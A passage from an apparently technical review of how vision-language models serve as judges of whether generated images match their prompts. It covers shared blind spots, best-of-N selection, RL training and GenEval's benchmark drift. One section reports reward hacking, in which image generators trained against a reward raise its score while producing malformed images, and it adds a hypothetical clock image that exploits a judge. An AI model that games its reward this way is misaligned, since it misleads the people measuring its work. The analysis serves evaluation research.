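| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 897 of 992 (90%) | 73 of 208 (35%) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 832 of 992 (84%) | 128 of 208 (62%) |

Wang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL was reliable at judging simple content such as colours, but much less reliable at judging physical contact between subjects or whether features were consistent across objects. It passed nearly twice as many wrong items as the other two judges.

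This should not be attributed to shared captions. Only two of the ten generators, Qwen-Image and Z-Image, come from Alibaba, and Qwen2.5-VL also wrongly failed more of the correct items, which suggests that it is a weaker judge overall. It dates from January 2025, so the comparison is partly between older and newer models. Whatever the cause, a developer who still uses Qwen2.5-VL as a judge could catch many of the errors it misses by using a newer judge from another family.

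The two stronger judges still passed about a third of what people rejected. Two people independently sorted Gemini's 168 disagreements with the majority by their main cause:

| Main cause | Wrongly passed | Wrongly failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several conditions or logical combinations | 20 | 28 | 48 |
| Unclear positions, relations or actions | 19 | 22 | 41 |
| Borderline visual evidence | 16 | 20 | 36 |
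| Text in the image | 8 | 14 | 22 |
| Subjective or vague requirement | 10 | 11 | 21 |
| Total | 73 | 95 | 168 |

More than half of the wrongly passed items fall into the first two groups. Captioners also have trouble with positions and relations, so such errors might get past a judge from any of these families. The table does not prove this, because a captioner and Gemini could both be poor at spatial relations and still misread different pictures.

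The number of wrong items that several judges all passed would be better evidence. Of the 208 wrong items, Gemini and GPT-5.6 should have passed about 24 in common if their errors were unrelated, and 68 if their errors overlapped completely. Wang and colleagues must have the data to calculate this overlap, but they report only each judge's total.

Oh and colleagues report that their two judges, Qwen and Gemma, agreed least often on counts (85.1%) and text in the image (87.6%). When two judges disagree about whether a claim is true, at least one is wrong, so these judges make some errors on this content that they do not share. A judge from a second family is therefore most informative for counts and text. When the two agree, they may both be right or both be wrong, and finding out which requires people's answers.

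### Why unrelated judges can make the same mistakes

Some images are hard for both people and models to judge. In Wang and colleagues' data, Gemini was most accurate on the kinds of content that people agreed about most. Its accuracy was 90% for style, where pairs of annotators gave the same answer 94% of the time, and 80% for logical reasoning, where they agreed 86% of the time. Across the ten kinds of content, the correlation between Gemini's accuracy and annotator agreement was 0.97. Some of the judges' apparent errors are therefore disagreements about unclear pictures or loosely worded requirements, and using a different judge would not resolve them.

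Difficulty is only part of the explanation, though. Wang and colleagues also compared each annotator with the majority of the other four and found 94.8% agreement where that majority was clear. Gemini agreed with the majority of all five on 86% of items. The two figures are not strictly comparable, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that people can reliably see some things Gemini gets wrong.

VLMs from different companies may also contain similar image encoders. Koyama and colleagues list the components of their ten openly available models. Four use CLIP, and four use SigLIP, a model of the same type, with two of those also using a second encoder. If CLIP drops a detail, all four VLMs that rely on it lose that detail.

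This argument is based on how the models work, and none of these studies tested it by changing only the encoder. A shared language model or shared training data may also matter, at least when the judge is scoring text, because the four VLMs with Qwen language models tended to favour each other's captions even though their image encoders differ.

Training data is another likely source of shared errors. Many developers start from the same public collections of web images, in which some arrangements are rare. Models trained on these collections may all become biased toward the usual arrangement, whatever their architecture. The developers of GPT-4o and Gemini disclose so little about their training data that Koyama and colleagues could not determine whether shared data explains the preferences they found between unrelated models.

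Developers also train their models on the output of other models. The LLaVA-OneVision team, for example, used detailed image descriptions written by LLaVA-NeXT-34B. If LLaVA-NeXT regularly misdescribes a kind of image, the newer model is trained to make the same mistakes. A model can also be trained on the output of another company's model, and then you can't tell from their names that the two are connected.

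Wang and colleagues' second judge is such a mixture. They wanted a judge that others could run without paying for Gemini, so they fine-tuned a 72-billion-parameter VLM based on Qwen to grade like Gemini 2.5 Pro, using 300,000 of Gemini's evaluations. It matched people's answers on 83% of the 1,200 items, compared with 76% for Qwen2.5-VL-72B and 86% for Gemini.

The published figures suggest that this judge makes different mistakes from Gemini. Its agreement with people after correction for chance (Cohen's κ) was 0.57, slightly higher than Gemini's 0.53, but its accuracy was lower. Given how many items people accepted, this is possible only if nearly all of its errors were rejections of correct items. The rounded figures imply that it passed fewer than 20 of the 208 wrong items, compared with Gemini's 73, and failed about a fifth of the correct ones. This is a strange result for a model trained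 to imitate Gemini, and Wang and colleagues do not comment on it. If the figures are right, a judge built on a Qwen model can be far stricter than judges from other families.

Combining judges helps with some of these problems. Koyama and colleagues trained a weighted average of five judges to match human ratings of captions. The five models' values for their own captions were between 1.05 and 3.03, while the combined judge's values for the same captions were between −0.90 and 0.67. The combined judge also agreed with human ratings about as well as GPT-4o alone. Averaging worked because the five judges favoured different captioners, so their preferences partly cancelled out. Errors shared by all five would not cancel, and three of the five contain a SigLIP image encoder.

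## What happens when images are selected or generators trained with such a judge?

Developers use VLMs to choose images as well as to grade them. In best-of-N selection, the generator draws N images for a prompt and a VLM keeps the one it scores highest. A developer can also train the generator on images that a VLM rates highly, or optimise it directly for a higher VLM score. These methods make images match their prompts better when the VLM scores them correctly, but they also favour wrong images that the VLM scores as correct. A judge with similar weaknesses will then pass many of those images.

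### Why selection concentrates errors

Suppose that 5% of a generator's images for a difficult prompt are correct, 10% are wrong in a way the picker misreads as correct, and 85% are wrong in a way it recognises. The picker can't tell the first two groups apart, so if the 16 images include any from either group, it chooses one of those at random. In this invented example, the judge has the same blind spot as the picker.

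| | One random image | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5.0% | 30.9% |
| Wrong, and the VLMs misread it | 10.0% | 61.7% |
| Wrong, and the VLMs recognise it | 85.0% | 7.4% |
| Judge's score | 15.0% | 92.6% |
| False pass rate (f) | 10.5% | 89.3% |

Selection makes a correct image six times as likely, but it also raises the inflation from 10 points to almost 62. Drawing more images would hardly help. If c is the share of correct images and b the share of wrong images that the picker misreads, the share of correct picks levels off at

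c / (c + b)

which is one third here. The same calculation gave 83.3% for the "left" prompts in the cup example.

On easier prompts the harm is small. If 60% of the images are correct and 4% are wrong but misread as correct, about 94% of the picks are correct. Using a judge whose mistakes are independent of the picker's also limits the damage. If it passed a tenth of the wrong picks, its score for the difficult prompt would be 37.8%, only 7 points too high.

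### Best of 16 against reinforcement learning

Bhatnagar's *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (November 2026) includes human labels for images that a VLM picked. It compares best-of-16 selection with reinforcement learning (RL) as ways of improving the generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. In RL, the generator draws images, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of image more likely. The RL version came from the public project Flow-GRPO, which used the object detector behind GenEval as its reward.

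The test had 398 new prompts in GenEval's style, such as "a photo of a green laptop left of a pink pizza". The picker, InternVL3.5-8B, answered a single VQAScore-style question about each of the 16 images. Bhatnagar then compared its choice with one random image from the RL generator, using two automatic judges:

- The VLM judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, answered separate questions about the objects, counts, colours and positions.
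- The detector judge located objects with a detector called OWLv2, applied GenEval's rules to them and used CLIP to name their colours.

Three people also labelled the images without knowing the study's hypotheses or which generator had made each image. Two of them labelled the same 100 images and agreed on 98.

| Judged by | Best of 16 | RL generator | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70.4% | 75.9% | −5.5 points |
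| VLM judge | 77.1% | 76.6% | +0.5 points |
| Detector judge | 59.5% | 70.4% | −10.8 points |

People preferred the RL generator. The VLM judge's scores showed no real difference, and the RL generator's lead was about twice as large with the detector judge as with people. The size of the difference in people's judgments was uncertain (95% interval −10.3 to −0.8 points), so Bhatnagar repeated the comparison with new images and a plan written in advance. This time the picked images were 6.5 points behind according to people and 3.5 points ahead according to the VLM judge.

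Applying the score formula to the first set of images shows where the VLM judge went wrong. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages.

| | Best of 16 | RL generator |
|---|---|---|
| Correct images, according to people | 280 | 302 |
| Correct images that the judge passed | 266 (95.0%) | 287 (95.0%) |
| Wrong images, according to people | 118 | 96 |
| Wrong images that the judge passed | 41 (34.7%) | 18 (18.8%) |
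| All images that the judge passed | 307 (77.1%) | 305 (76.6%) |

The judge recognised correct images equally well in both groups, so the RL generator, which made more of them, had 21 more correct images passed. But the picked group had 23 more wrong images passed, which put it two images ahead overall. If the judge had passed 18.8% of the wrong images in both groups, the picked images would have scored 4.2 points lower than the RL generator's, close to the 5.5-point gap that people found.

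A stricter pass mark did not solve the problem. When Bhatnagar raised the probability required to pass an answer from 0.5 to 0.82, the share of wrong picks that the judge passed in the second set of images fell only from 40.9% to 40.0%.

### Where the picker and the judge failed

Almost all of the difference people saw came from the 79 prompts that specified a position. On these, people put the picked images 36.7 points behind the RL generator, but the VLM judge put them only 6.3 points behind. On the other 319 prompts, people put the picked images 2.2 points ahead, a difference that could be due to chance.

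People rejected 40 of the 79 images picked for position prompts. If the judge recognised correct images as reliably here as elsewhere, it must have passed more than half of those 40. The picker and judge were therefore weakest on position, which includes left and right, the running example of a blind spot.

Selection may not explain the whole difference in false pass rates. Of the RL generator's 96 wrong images, only 11 came from position prompts, while 49 came from prompts with two counted groups, such as "three books and four bottles". A judge that was worse at positions than at counting would pass more of the wrong picks even if nobody had selected them.

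A second picker gives some evidence that selection itself makes the judge pass a larger share of wrong images. In the repeat comparison, the larger InternVL3.5-38B chose from the same 16 images as the 8B model. People accepted 75.4% of its choices and 71.1% of the smaller model's. The VLM judge scored the larger model's choices at 81.9%. If the judge recognised the correct ones as often as it did for the smaller model, it passed about 47% of the wrong ones, up from 40.9%. This fits the argument that a better picker rejects the obvious errors and leaves the deceptive ones, but the increase is only a few images and could be due to chance.

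Accuracy also levelled off, as predicted. Bhatnagar generated up to 128 images for each of 156 hard prompts and counted an image as correct only if both automatic judges passed it. With the VLM picker, 30.9% of the final choices were correct at 128 images, and the curve had been flat since about 120. A picker that always found a correct image when there was one would have reached 76.9%, so the VLM often failed to choose a correct image that the generator had drawn.

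For positions, however, the generator was often at fault too. When people checked eight unselected images per prompt, they found a correct one for only 51.9% of position prompts. A single image from the RL generator was correct for 92.4%.

### Other VLM judges made the same mistake

The picker and the VLM judge come from different developers, but both contain a Qwen3 language model. Bhatnagar therefore asked two more models the judge's questions about the images from both comparisons. One was Idefics3-8B, whose language model is Llama 3.1, and the other was Qwen3-VL-32B, a larger model from the same family as the judge. Each pair of figures gives the first comparison and then the repeat.

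| Judge | Wrong picks passed | Wrong RL images passed | Best of 16 minus RL, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | −5.5 / −6.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 34.7% / 40.9% | 18.8% / 6.7% | +0.5 / +3.5 |
| Idefics3-8B | 32.2% / 35.7% | 17.7% / 10.1% | −3.8 / −0.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 33.1% / 35.7% | 14.6% / 7.9% | −1.5 / −0.8 |

All three judges passed many more of the wrong picks than of the RL generator's wrong images, so neither a different language model nor a larger judge removed the problem. Idefics3 came closest to people's result in the first comparison, partly because it also passed a smaller share of the correct picks (86.4%) than of the correct RL images (92.1%). This second error offset some of the effect of passing so many wrong picks.

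### The detector judge favoured the generator trained on its relative

The detector judge was wrong for a different reason. It passed few wrong images from either source, but it passed 89.7% of the RL generator's correct images and only 78.9% of the correct picks. The difference between those two rates enters the formula for a reported gain through the term for correct images.

Most of the unevenness came from prompts that named a colour. On these, the detector judge passed 81.8% of the RL generator's correct images and 60.7% of the correct picks, a difference of 21 points, compared with about 5 points on other prompts. The judge and the reward used to train the RL generator checked colours with the same CLIP classifier, so the generator may have learned to draw colours that this classifier recognises easily.

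Sharing that classifier cannot be the whole explanation. When Bhatnagar replaced it with SigLIP, which was not used in the training, the difference on colour prompts was still 20.6 points in the first comparison and 12.6 in the repeat, compared with 22.8 and 23.1 for CLIP on the same image files. The generator may have learned to produce colours that suit any program that cuts out an object and names its colour. The VLM judges, which see the whole picture, were much less uneven on colours.

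The RL training still improved the generator a lot. In a later check, people accepted 58.0% of the original generator's images and 79.1% of the RL generator's, a gain of 21.1 points. On a larger set of images, 41.2% and 68.0% passed both automatic judges, a gain of 26.8 points. Compared with the human results, the automatic pass rates were too low for both generators and overstated the gain by nearly 6 points.

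On position prompts, people accepted 26.6% of the original generator's images and 92.4% of the RL generator's. GenEval's detector measures where objects are, so the generator could learn about positions from the reward even if it had not learned about them from its training captions. Bhatnagar cites earlier work that attributes part of generators' trouble with positions to captions that rarely mention them.

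### Training on a VLM's preferences

The same risk exists when a generator is trained using a VLM's judgments. *DreamSync* (Sun, Fu and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early method of this kind and applied it to the generator SDXL. For each of about 28,000 prompts, SDXL produced eight images. The VLM BLIP-2 then answered TIFA-style questions about each image, and a second model rated its visual appeal. The researchers discarded images below a threshold on either measure, kept the most attractive of the rest for each prompt, and fine-tuned SDXL on them. They repeated the process three times.

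They also tested whether the gains depended on using BLIP-2 as the judge:

| Measure | Judge | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIFA | BLIP-2 | 83.5 | 85.2 | 1.7 |
| TIFA | PaLI | 90.1 | 92.0 | 1.9 |
| DSG | PaLI | 83.4 | 86.3 | 2.9 |
| DSG questions | People | 70.9 | 74.3 | 3.4 |

The gain was no smaller when the images were scored by people or by PaLI, which had played no part in the selection. PaLI's DSG scores were about 12 points higher than people's both before and after training, so the difference largely cancelled out when Sun and colleagues compared the two versions. The selection was also mild, since an image only needed a BLIP-2 score above 0.9 and the final choice was based on visual appeal. A method that always took the image BLIP-2 scored highest from a larger set would be more likely to pick images that BLIP-2 had overrated.

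Reinforcement learning pushes a generator toward higher scores from its judge for thousands of steps. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, January 2026) examines what happens when a generator learns to raise its reward without a matching improvement in its images. The researchers trained Janus-Pro-1B with several rewards, including a model that predicts people's preferences, an object detector, and a VLM fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt.

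Each reward rose during training, while measures of other qualities often fell. With the preference reward, colours became unnaturally vivid and images matched their prompts less well. With the detector or VLM reward, appearance scores fell. Even VQAScore, which also measures how well an image matches its prompt, did not rise consistently under the VLM reward. On the separate WISE benchmark, however, the VLM reward raised the score for consistency with the prompt from 0.242 to 0.321, so the training probably did improve prompt following somewhat.

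All the rewards also led to malformed images, such as distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images in which people had marked one as malformed and the other as sound. The VLM reward scored the sound image higher in 39 pairs, the malformed image higher in 14, and both the same in 149.

Those ties are not necessarily mistakes about prompt fidelity. A bent racket may still count as a racket, and a judge of prompt matching hasn't been told to penalise its shape. When asked specifically about unrealistic flaws, Qwen2.5-VL-7B favoured the sound image in 161 of the pairs. The researchers had refined that question with labelled examples, so it may work less well on new kinds of flaw. Still, the result suggests that a VLM can overlook an error it is able to see when nobody asks about it.

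A VLM can also steer an image while it is being generated. *Test-time Scaling of Diffusions with Flow Maps* (Sabour, Albergo and colleagues, 2025) predicts the finished image from an early, noisy stage, then uses the VLM's score to adjust the unfinished image so that it scores higher. One of the paper's prompts is for an analogue clock showing exactly 4:45, which ordinary generation tends to get wrong. The method can reach images that a generator would rarely produce by itself, so it can find correct images that best-of-16 would miss.

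Selection or training could equally find rare images that exploit a weakness in the judge. In a hypothetical case, a VLM that reads digits better than clock hands might reward a clock with "4:45" written on its face, wherever the hands pointed. Hong and colleagues cite earlier researchers who suspected that this kind of exploitation, called reward hacking, is especially likely with methods that have direct access to the reward's gradient, which shows how to change the image to raise its score.

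### What a generator learns from a critic

A VLM's written feedback can influence a generator in ways that a prompt-matching score does not measure. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (Li, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) studied training with a critic, a VLM that finds an error in a generated image and writes a better prompt. The critic, Qwen3-VL-32B, was meant to correct one detail but usually rewrote the whole scene. When a generator drew three monkeys for the prompt "four brown monkeys", the critic's new prompt specified four but also put them on a mossy log in golden sunset light. Across three generators, 59% to 74% of its revisions added a setting or lighting the user had not requested.

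An existing method, which the paper calls a positive self-teacher, trains the generator to respond to the user's prompt as it would to the critic's full revision. Another, the cross-author pair, contrasts the revision with a short description of the faulty image. Li and colleagues propose a third method, Hindsight Twins, in which the critic describes the scene but leaves a gap. The researchers fill the gap once with the correct detail ("four brown monkeys") and once with the error ("three brown monkeys"). The generator learns only from the difference between its responses to the two versions, so details they share, such as the log and the sunset, largely cancel out.

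One experiment measured how much of the critic's style reached the generator. The critic was told always to describe warm sunset light, and another VLM then estimated how many of the generated images had such light.

| Training method | Qwen-Image-2512 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4% | 2.2% |
| Positive self-teacher | 87.1% | 82.1% |
| Cross-author pair | 98.6% | 99.6% |
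| Hindsight Twins | 1.2% | 2.4% |

With the cross-author pair, Qwen-Image-2512's Soft-TIFA score rose from 31.8 to 37.6 even though nearly every image now had sunset light. None of the judge's questions covered unrequested lighting, so this could happen without the judge misreading anything. The habit sometimes hurt the score, however, as when the same method lowered Stable Diffusion's from 19.6 to 16.0.

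The sunset critic was an artificial test, but the ordinary critic also affected the images. After training with the positive self-teacher, the share of Stable Diffusion images with a plain background fell from 62.2% to 48.2%, presumably because the critic kept adding scenery.

These results show more directly than the earlier experiments with captions as prompts that a VLM's habits can pass into a generator, because here the generator's weights changed. But the text was a revised prompt, not a caption of a training photograph, and the habit was stylistic. So the experiment doesn't show that a misreading, such as confusing left and right, would pass into the generator the same way.

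Li and colleagues' results support the distinction between systematic and random errors. When they replaced half of the valid critiques with critiques of unrelated images, Hindsight Twins still raised Stable Diffusion's score from 19.6 to 28.4, compared with 30.9 when all the critiques were valid. By contrast, a consistent instruction about sunsets changed almost every picture under the older methods.

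### Do the gains shrink with a less related judge?

In the main experiment with the ordinary critic, the official judge was Qwen3-VL-8B, from the critic's own family. Li and colleagues also used InternVL3.5-38B as a second judge with the same questions. These are the geometric Soft-TIFA scores before and after training with Hindsight Twins, on prompts that were not in the training set:

| Generator | Qwen judge | Gain | InternVL judge | Gain |
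|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 33.9 → 44.7 | 10.8 | 50.4 → 59.2 | 8.8 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 19.6 → 30.7 | 11.1 | 35.4 → 47.9 | 12.5 |
| FLUX.2-klein | 23.5 → 25.4 | 1.9 | 40.9 → 43.9 | 3.0 |

The Qwen generator gained more under the Qwen judge than under the InternVL judge, while the other two generators gained less. This difference may not reflect favouritism, because the InternVL judge's scores started higher and had less room to rise. As a share of the points still missing before training, the gains were larger under the InternVL judge for all three generators. Scores on GenEval, which doesn't use a VLM as a judge, also rose by 3.4, 6.8 and 1.1 points respectively, though on different prompts.

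The gains from training were therefore not limited to one family of judges. But the two judges are not entirely separate, because InternVL3.5 contains a Qwen3 language model, as Bhatnagar points out. An error that both judges share could have inflated the scores in both columns.

### How much depends on the models being related?

In Bhatnagar's experiment, most of the leniency towards picked images seems to be common to VLMs. Averaged over the two comparisons, Qwen3-VL-8B's false pass rate was 25 points higher for the picked images than for the RL generator's images. For Idefics3, which does not share the picker's language model, it was 20 points higher. The 5-point difference could be an effect of the shared language model, but the uncertainty on each figure is larger than 5 points.

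Bhatnagar also tried two pickers that are less closely related to the Qwen judge, Gemma-3-12B and CLIP-FlanT5. Their choices scored lower with that judge than InternVL's had, which Bhatnagar takes as a sign that a judge most easily overlooks the mistakes of a similar picker. However, the two were also worse pickers:

| Picker | Best of 16 minus RL, Qwen judge alone | Best of 16 minus RL, both judges must pass | Difference in points |
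|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | +2.0 | −9.3 | 11.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B | −1.2 | −11.4 | 10.2 |
| CLIP-FlanT5 | −2.5 | −13.9 | 11.4 |

The last column is almost the same for all three pickers, but we would expect it to be clearly largest for InternVL if the Qwen judge were especially lenient towards a related picker. This is only a rough test, because people did not label the choices of the other two pickers.

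None of these experiments varied the captioner. Stable Diffusion 3, the predecessor of Bhatnagar's generator, was trained on captions from CogVLM, which has no known link to the Qwen judge. The results therefore show that a judge with no known link to the captioner can badly underestimate the errors in selected images, but not how much worse the underestimate would be if the two were related.

Selection can repair a fault that came from the captions, but only if the picker does not share it. In the cup example, the generator was right for 83.3% of "left" prompts, and all its errors were images that the captioner misread. If the captioner were also the picker, it would accept every image, so best-of-16 would still be right 83.3% of the time, and training on its choices would repeat the error. A picker that passed 95% of correct images and 20% of wrong ones, with mistakes unrelated to the captioner's,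 would raise the figure to about 96%.

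## Is a judge unrelated to the captioner always the better judge?

Independence means only that a judge's errors are unrelated to the captioner's, so an independent judge may still make many errors. A coin toss, for example, is unrelated to every captioner, but it would give every generator a score of about 50%. The original GenEval, which many developers still report, is a useful test case because its judge contains no VLM.

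### How GenEval judges an image

Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023), in *GenEval*, built 553 short prompts from templates, such as "a photo of three cups". The objects come from the 80 categories in the COCO photographs. The prompts ask for one object, two objects, a number of objects from two to four, an object of a given colour, two objects in a given position, or two objects of different colours. GenEval then judges each image as follows:

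1. Mask2Former, an object detector trained on COCO, outlines the objects it recognises and gives each a confidence between 0 and 1. GenEval ignores objects below 0.3. For counting prompts it ignores those below 0.9, because the detector tends to find too many copies.
2. For positions, a program compares the centres of the boxes around the two objects. It accepts "left of" only if the centres are far enough apart for boxes of that size.
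3. For colours, the program cuts out the object, replaces the background with grey, and has CLIP choose the best match from a list of colour names.
4. The image passes only if everything in the prompt is correct. The overall score is the average pass rate across the six types of prompt.

The detector was trained on outlines that people drew on photographs, so it has little in common with a VLM captioner. It also never receives the prompt, so it can't be biased towards answering "yes" as many VLMs are.

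GenEval isn't completely separate from DALL-E 3's captioner, though. It uses CLIP to check colours in two of its six types of prompt, which make up a third of the score, and CLIP also supplied the captioner's image input. If CLIP confuses two colours, GenEval and the captioner could make the same mistake. Researchers also train captioning models on COCO, as Hirota and colleagues did with BLIP, so GenEval's detector and a captioner may have learned from the same photographs.

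When GenEval was new, it agreed with people on 83% of 1,200 images, while pairs of annotators agreed on 88%. On the 860 images where all five annotators gave the same answer, GenEval agreed with them 91% of the time. Ghosh and colleagues found that it had trouble with objects that have holes, overlapping objects of the same kind, and clip art.

### The 2025 audit

In December 2025, Kamath and colleagues repeated the comparison with eight generators. Six of them also received longer, rewritten versions of the prompts. Three people judged each image, for a total of 23,226 annotations. These are the results for the original prompts:

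| Generator | GenEval | People | GenEval minus people | Score expected with s = 0.87 and f = 0.13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | +2.3 | 44.5 |
| SDXL | 53.5 | 56.6 | −3.1 | 54.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 69.8 | 75.2 | −5.4 | 68.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 | −7.4 | 70.0 |
| Flux.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | −10.2 | 67.1 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 | −8.9 | 77.9 |
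| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | −11.0 | 81.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | −17.7 | 81.9 |

GenEval's scores were within about 3 points of human ratings for the two oldest generators but 17.7 points too low for Gemini. People ranked Gemini first, while GenEval ranked it behind both Qwen-Image and Bagel. Gemini's lead over Qwen-Image in the human ratings is small enough to be chance, but people rated it 5.4 points above Bagel, while GenEval scored it 3.4 points below.

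Some of the detector's mistakes are easy to explain. It mistook a dining table drawn by Bagel for a bench, probably because COCO's images usually show dining tables from above, with chairs or people around them. It also mistook a toothbrush for a bird when the toothbrush was floating, correctly, above a bus.

Kamath and colleagues call this loss of agreement between a fixed judge and people benchmark drift. Part of it occurs because better generators give a strict judge more correct images to fail. The last column of the table applies the score formula with the same pair of rates for all eight generators. The results are within 1.4 points of GenEval's scores for six of them, even though the gap between GenEval and people ranges from +2.3 to −11.0 across those six.

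GenEval scored Flux.1-dev 4.2 points and Gemini 6.5 points lower than those rates predict, which suggests that it passed a smaller share of their correct images. If f was still 0.13, s was about 0.81 for Flux.1-dev and 0.80 for Gemini. These values are only estimates, because other combinations of rates could produce the same totals. A drop like this for one generator can change its place in the ranking.

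The audit also showed that GenEval is nearly saturated. With rewritten prompts, people accepted between 94.8% and 96.7% of the images from Flux.1-dev, Bagel, Qwen-Image and Gemini, but GenEval gave these models scores between 79.6% and 87.2%. A developer could raise such a score considerably by making tables look more like those in COCO, without making the model follow prompts any better. A judge unrelated to the captioner may also be related to another part of training, as Bhatnagar's detector judge was related to the reward.

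### A VLM re-checks the failures

*EPIC* (Mun, Cho and Ok, 2026) describes a system that checks an image against each requirement of the prompt, then edits or redraws it if something is missing. The system scored 90.0% on the original GenEval, which failed 227 of its images. GPT-5.5 re-checked those failures and accepted 190 (83.7%), including all 19 from prompts that asked only for one or two objects. It accepted 32 of the 36 failed images from prompts about position, 35 of 41 for counts and 29 of 41 for single colours.

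The scores for each type of prompt imply that EPIC made 2,212 images. If GPT-5.5 was always right and GenEval never passed a wrong image, about 98% of them were correct. But GPT-5.5 checked only the images GenEval had failed, so the re-check could only raise the score and can't show how often GenEval passes wrong images.

GPT-5.5 is itself a VLM, and it may have been too lenient. In Wang and colleagues' data, its successor GPT-5.6 passed 91% of correct items and 33% of wrong ones. If GPT-5.5 had the same rates, about 198 of the 227 failed images would have been correct. Even if it passed 60% of wrong images, about 174 would have been correct. Leniency alone is unlikely to explain the result, although error rates from one set of images may not hold for another.

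A shared blind spot is harder to rule out, because it would make GPT-5.5 accept images that GenEval had correctly failed. Only human labels could settle this, and Mun and colleagues report none for these images.

GPT-5.5 also makes large errors on some content. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier Choice is a Benchmark Design Variable*, tested it on two difficult counting tasks. It scored traffic lights 10.6 points too high and clover leaflets 26.7 points too low.

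### VLM judges go out of date too

Replacing the detector with a VLM doesn't prevent benchmark drift. Kamath and colleagues compared Qwen2-VL (released in August 2024), Qwen2.5-VL (January 2025) and Qwen3-VL (September 2025). With VQAScore, each VLM agreed well with people on generators released before it, and less and less on later ones.

Newer generators may make subtler errors that are harder for any judge to detect. That can't be the whole explanation, because the newer VLMs still agreed well with people on some generators where the older ones no longer did. The newer VLMs are probably also better in other ways, so their release dates alone may not explain the difference.

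Soft-TIFA, which asks about one element at a time, lost less agreement on newer generators. Kamath and colleagues suggest that narrow questions depend less on the picture's overall look, but warn that the same decline could appear over a longer period.

A newer judge has less of an advantage on old images. Chen, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Language Models as Text-to-Image Model Evaluators*, applied VQAScore to the 800 images from TIFA's validation, all made by early generators. The rank correlation with human ratings was 0.75 for Qwen3-VL-32B, 0.70 for Qwen3-VL-8B, and 0.71 for the older CLIP-FlanT5.

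### Accuracy or independence?

A developer who wants an accurate judge for current generators therefore has reason to choose a recent VLM. But a recent VLM is more likely to be related to current captioners. Developers want the best available VLM for both captioning and judging, and a new VLM may have been trained on captions that an older one wrote in 2025, which is impossible for a detector from 2022. More accurate models may also share more of their remaining mistakes, as Kim and colleagues found for language models.

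This argument is based on how developers build models. No study has measured whether newer judges share more errors with captioners than older judges do, so the size of the trade-off is unknown.

In a made-up comparison, the first generator has a prompt fidelity of 60% and the second 65%. One judge is a detector that is strict but treats both generators alike. The other is a VLM that recognises nearly all correct images but shares a blind spot with the first generator's captioner, so it passes that generator's wrong images at twice the rate of the second's.

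| | First generator | Second generator | Second minus first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt fidelity | 60.0% | 65.0% | +5.0 |
| Detector: true pass rate (s) | 0.80 | 0.80 | |
| Detector: false pass rate (f) | 0.10 | 0.10 | |
| Detector: score | 52.0% | 55.5% | +3.5 |
| VLM: true pass rate (s) | 0.95 | 0.95 | |
| VLM: false pass rate (f) | 0.40 | 0.20 | |
| VLM: score | 73.0% | 68.8% | −4.2 |

The detector gives scores that are much too low but ranks the generators correctly. The VLM ranks them in reverse order, although it does slightly better on the usual measures. It agrees with people on 85.4% of the images, compared with 83.8% for the detector, and its scores are off by 8.4 points on average, compared with 8.8. The detector's rates are the lowest that *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* allowed for a judge it called reliable.

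Small changes to the example reverse the advice. If the VLM's false pass rate for the first generator were below about 0.29, it would rank the generators correctly. If the detector recognised only 74% of the second generator's correct images, it would score that generator 51.6% and rank it last. The GenEval audit estimated a drop in s of about that size for Gemini. A judge's error rates can therefore differ between generators because it shares a blind spot with the captioner or because some images look unfamiliar to it.

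The better judge for ranking image generators is the one whose error rates differ less from generator to generator. A developer has to measure this by comparing each judge's answers with people's answers on images from each generator, because it can't be determined from a judge's origin or average accuracy.

### Reversed rankings in a counting test

Li and colleagues found that a judge reversed people's ranking of two image generators when it counted objects and parts of objects, such as chairs and dresser drawers. People accepted 71.3% of the images from Alibaba's Z-Image and 66.6% of those from FLUX.2-dev. The judge, Qwen3.5-4B, ranked FLUX.2-dev higher with each of four sets of instructions. Its scores for Z-Image were within 3 points of people's, but it overrated FLUX.2-dev by 5.4 to 11.2 points.

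Family favouritism can't explain the Qwen judge's error, because it hurt a generator from the judge's own company. Much of the error came from traffic lights, because FLUX.2-dev often drew several signal heads on one pole and the written rules told annotators to reject such images. Two of the four sets of instructions gave the judge no way to reject an image, so part of the error comes from how the researchers used the judge. The human ranking is also less certain than it looks, since one of the researchers supplied all the labels for Z-Image, and leaving out the traffic lights changes the order.

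The detectors in the same study could be just as misleading. YOLO11s, a detector trained on COCO, scored Qwen-Image-2512's objects 13.6 points lower than people did. Choosing the best confidence threshold for each kind of object reduced the gap to 3.1 points, but the researchers picked those thresholds using the same images they were scoring.

Li and colleagues also trained versions of the YOLO11s detector on labelled examples of generated images. For whole objects, people put Qwen-Image-2512 about 24 points ahead of FLUX.2-dev, but the detector put it ahead by only 10. The detector was too strict on phones and chairs and far too lenient on traffic lights. Its total score was within 5 points of people's, but its agreement with them on individual images was barely better than chance. For parts such as drawers and turbine blades, however, a detector trained in the same way scored both generators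 within 1.4 points of people, so the kind of content made more difference here than the kind of judge.

### Can a judge be both current and unrelated?

Ghosh and colleagues designed GenEval so that others could replace its parts as better ones appeared. A recent benchmark, *NegT2IBench*, suggests that this works. In it, Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues (2026) test prompts that rule something out, such as "a non-red cup". Their judge uses recent specialist models to find objects, outline them, name colours and materials, and estimate depth. They compared it with eight VLM judges on 600 images, each labelled by three people.

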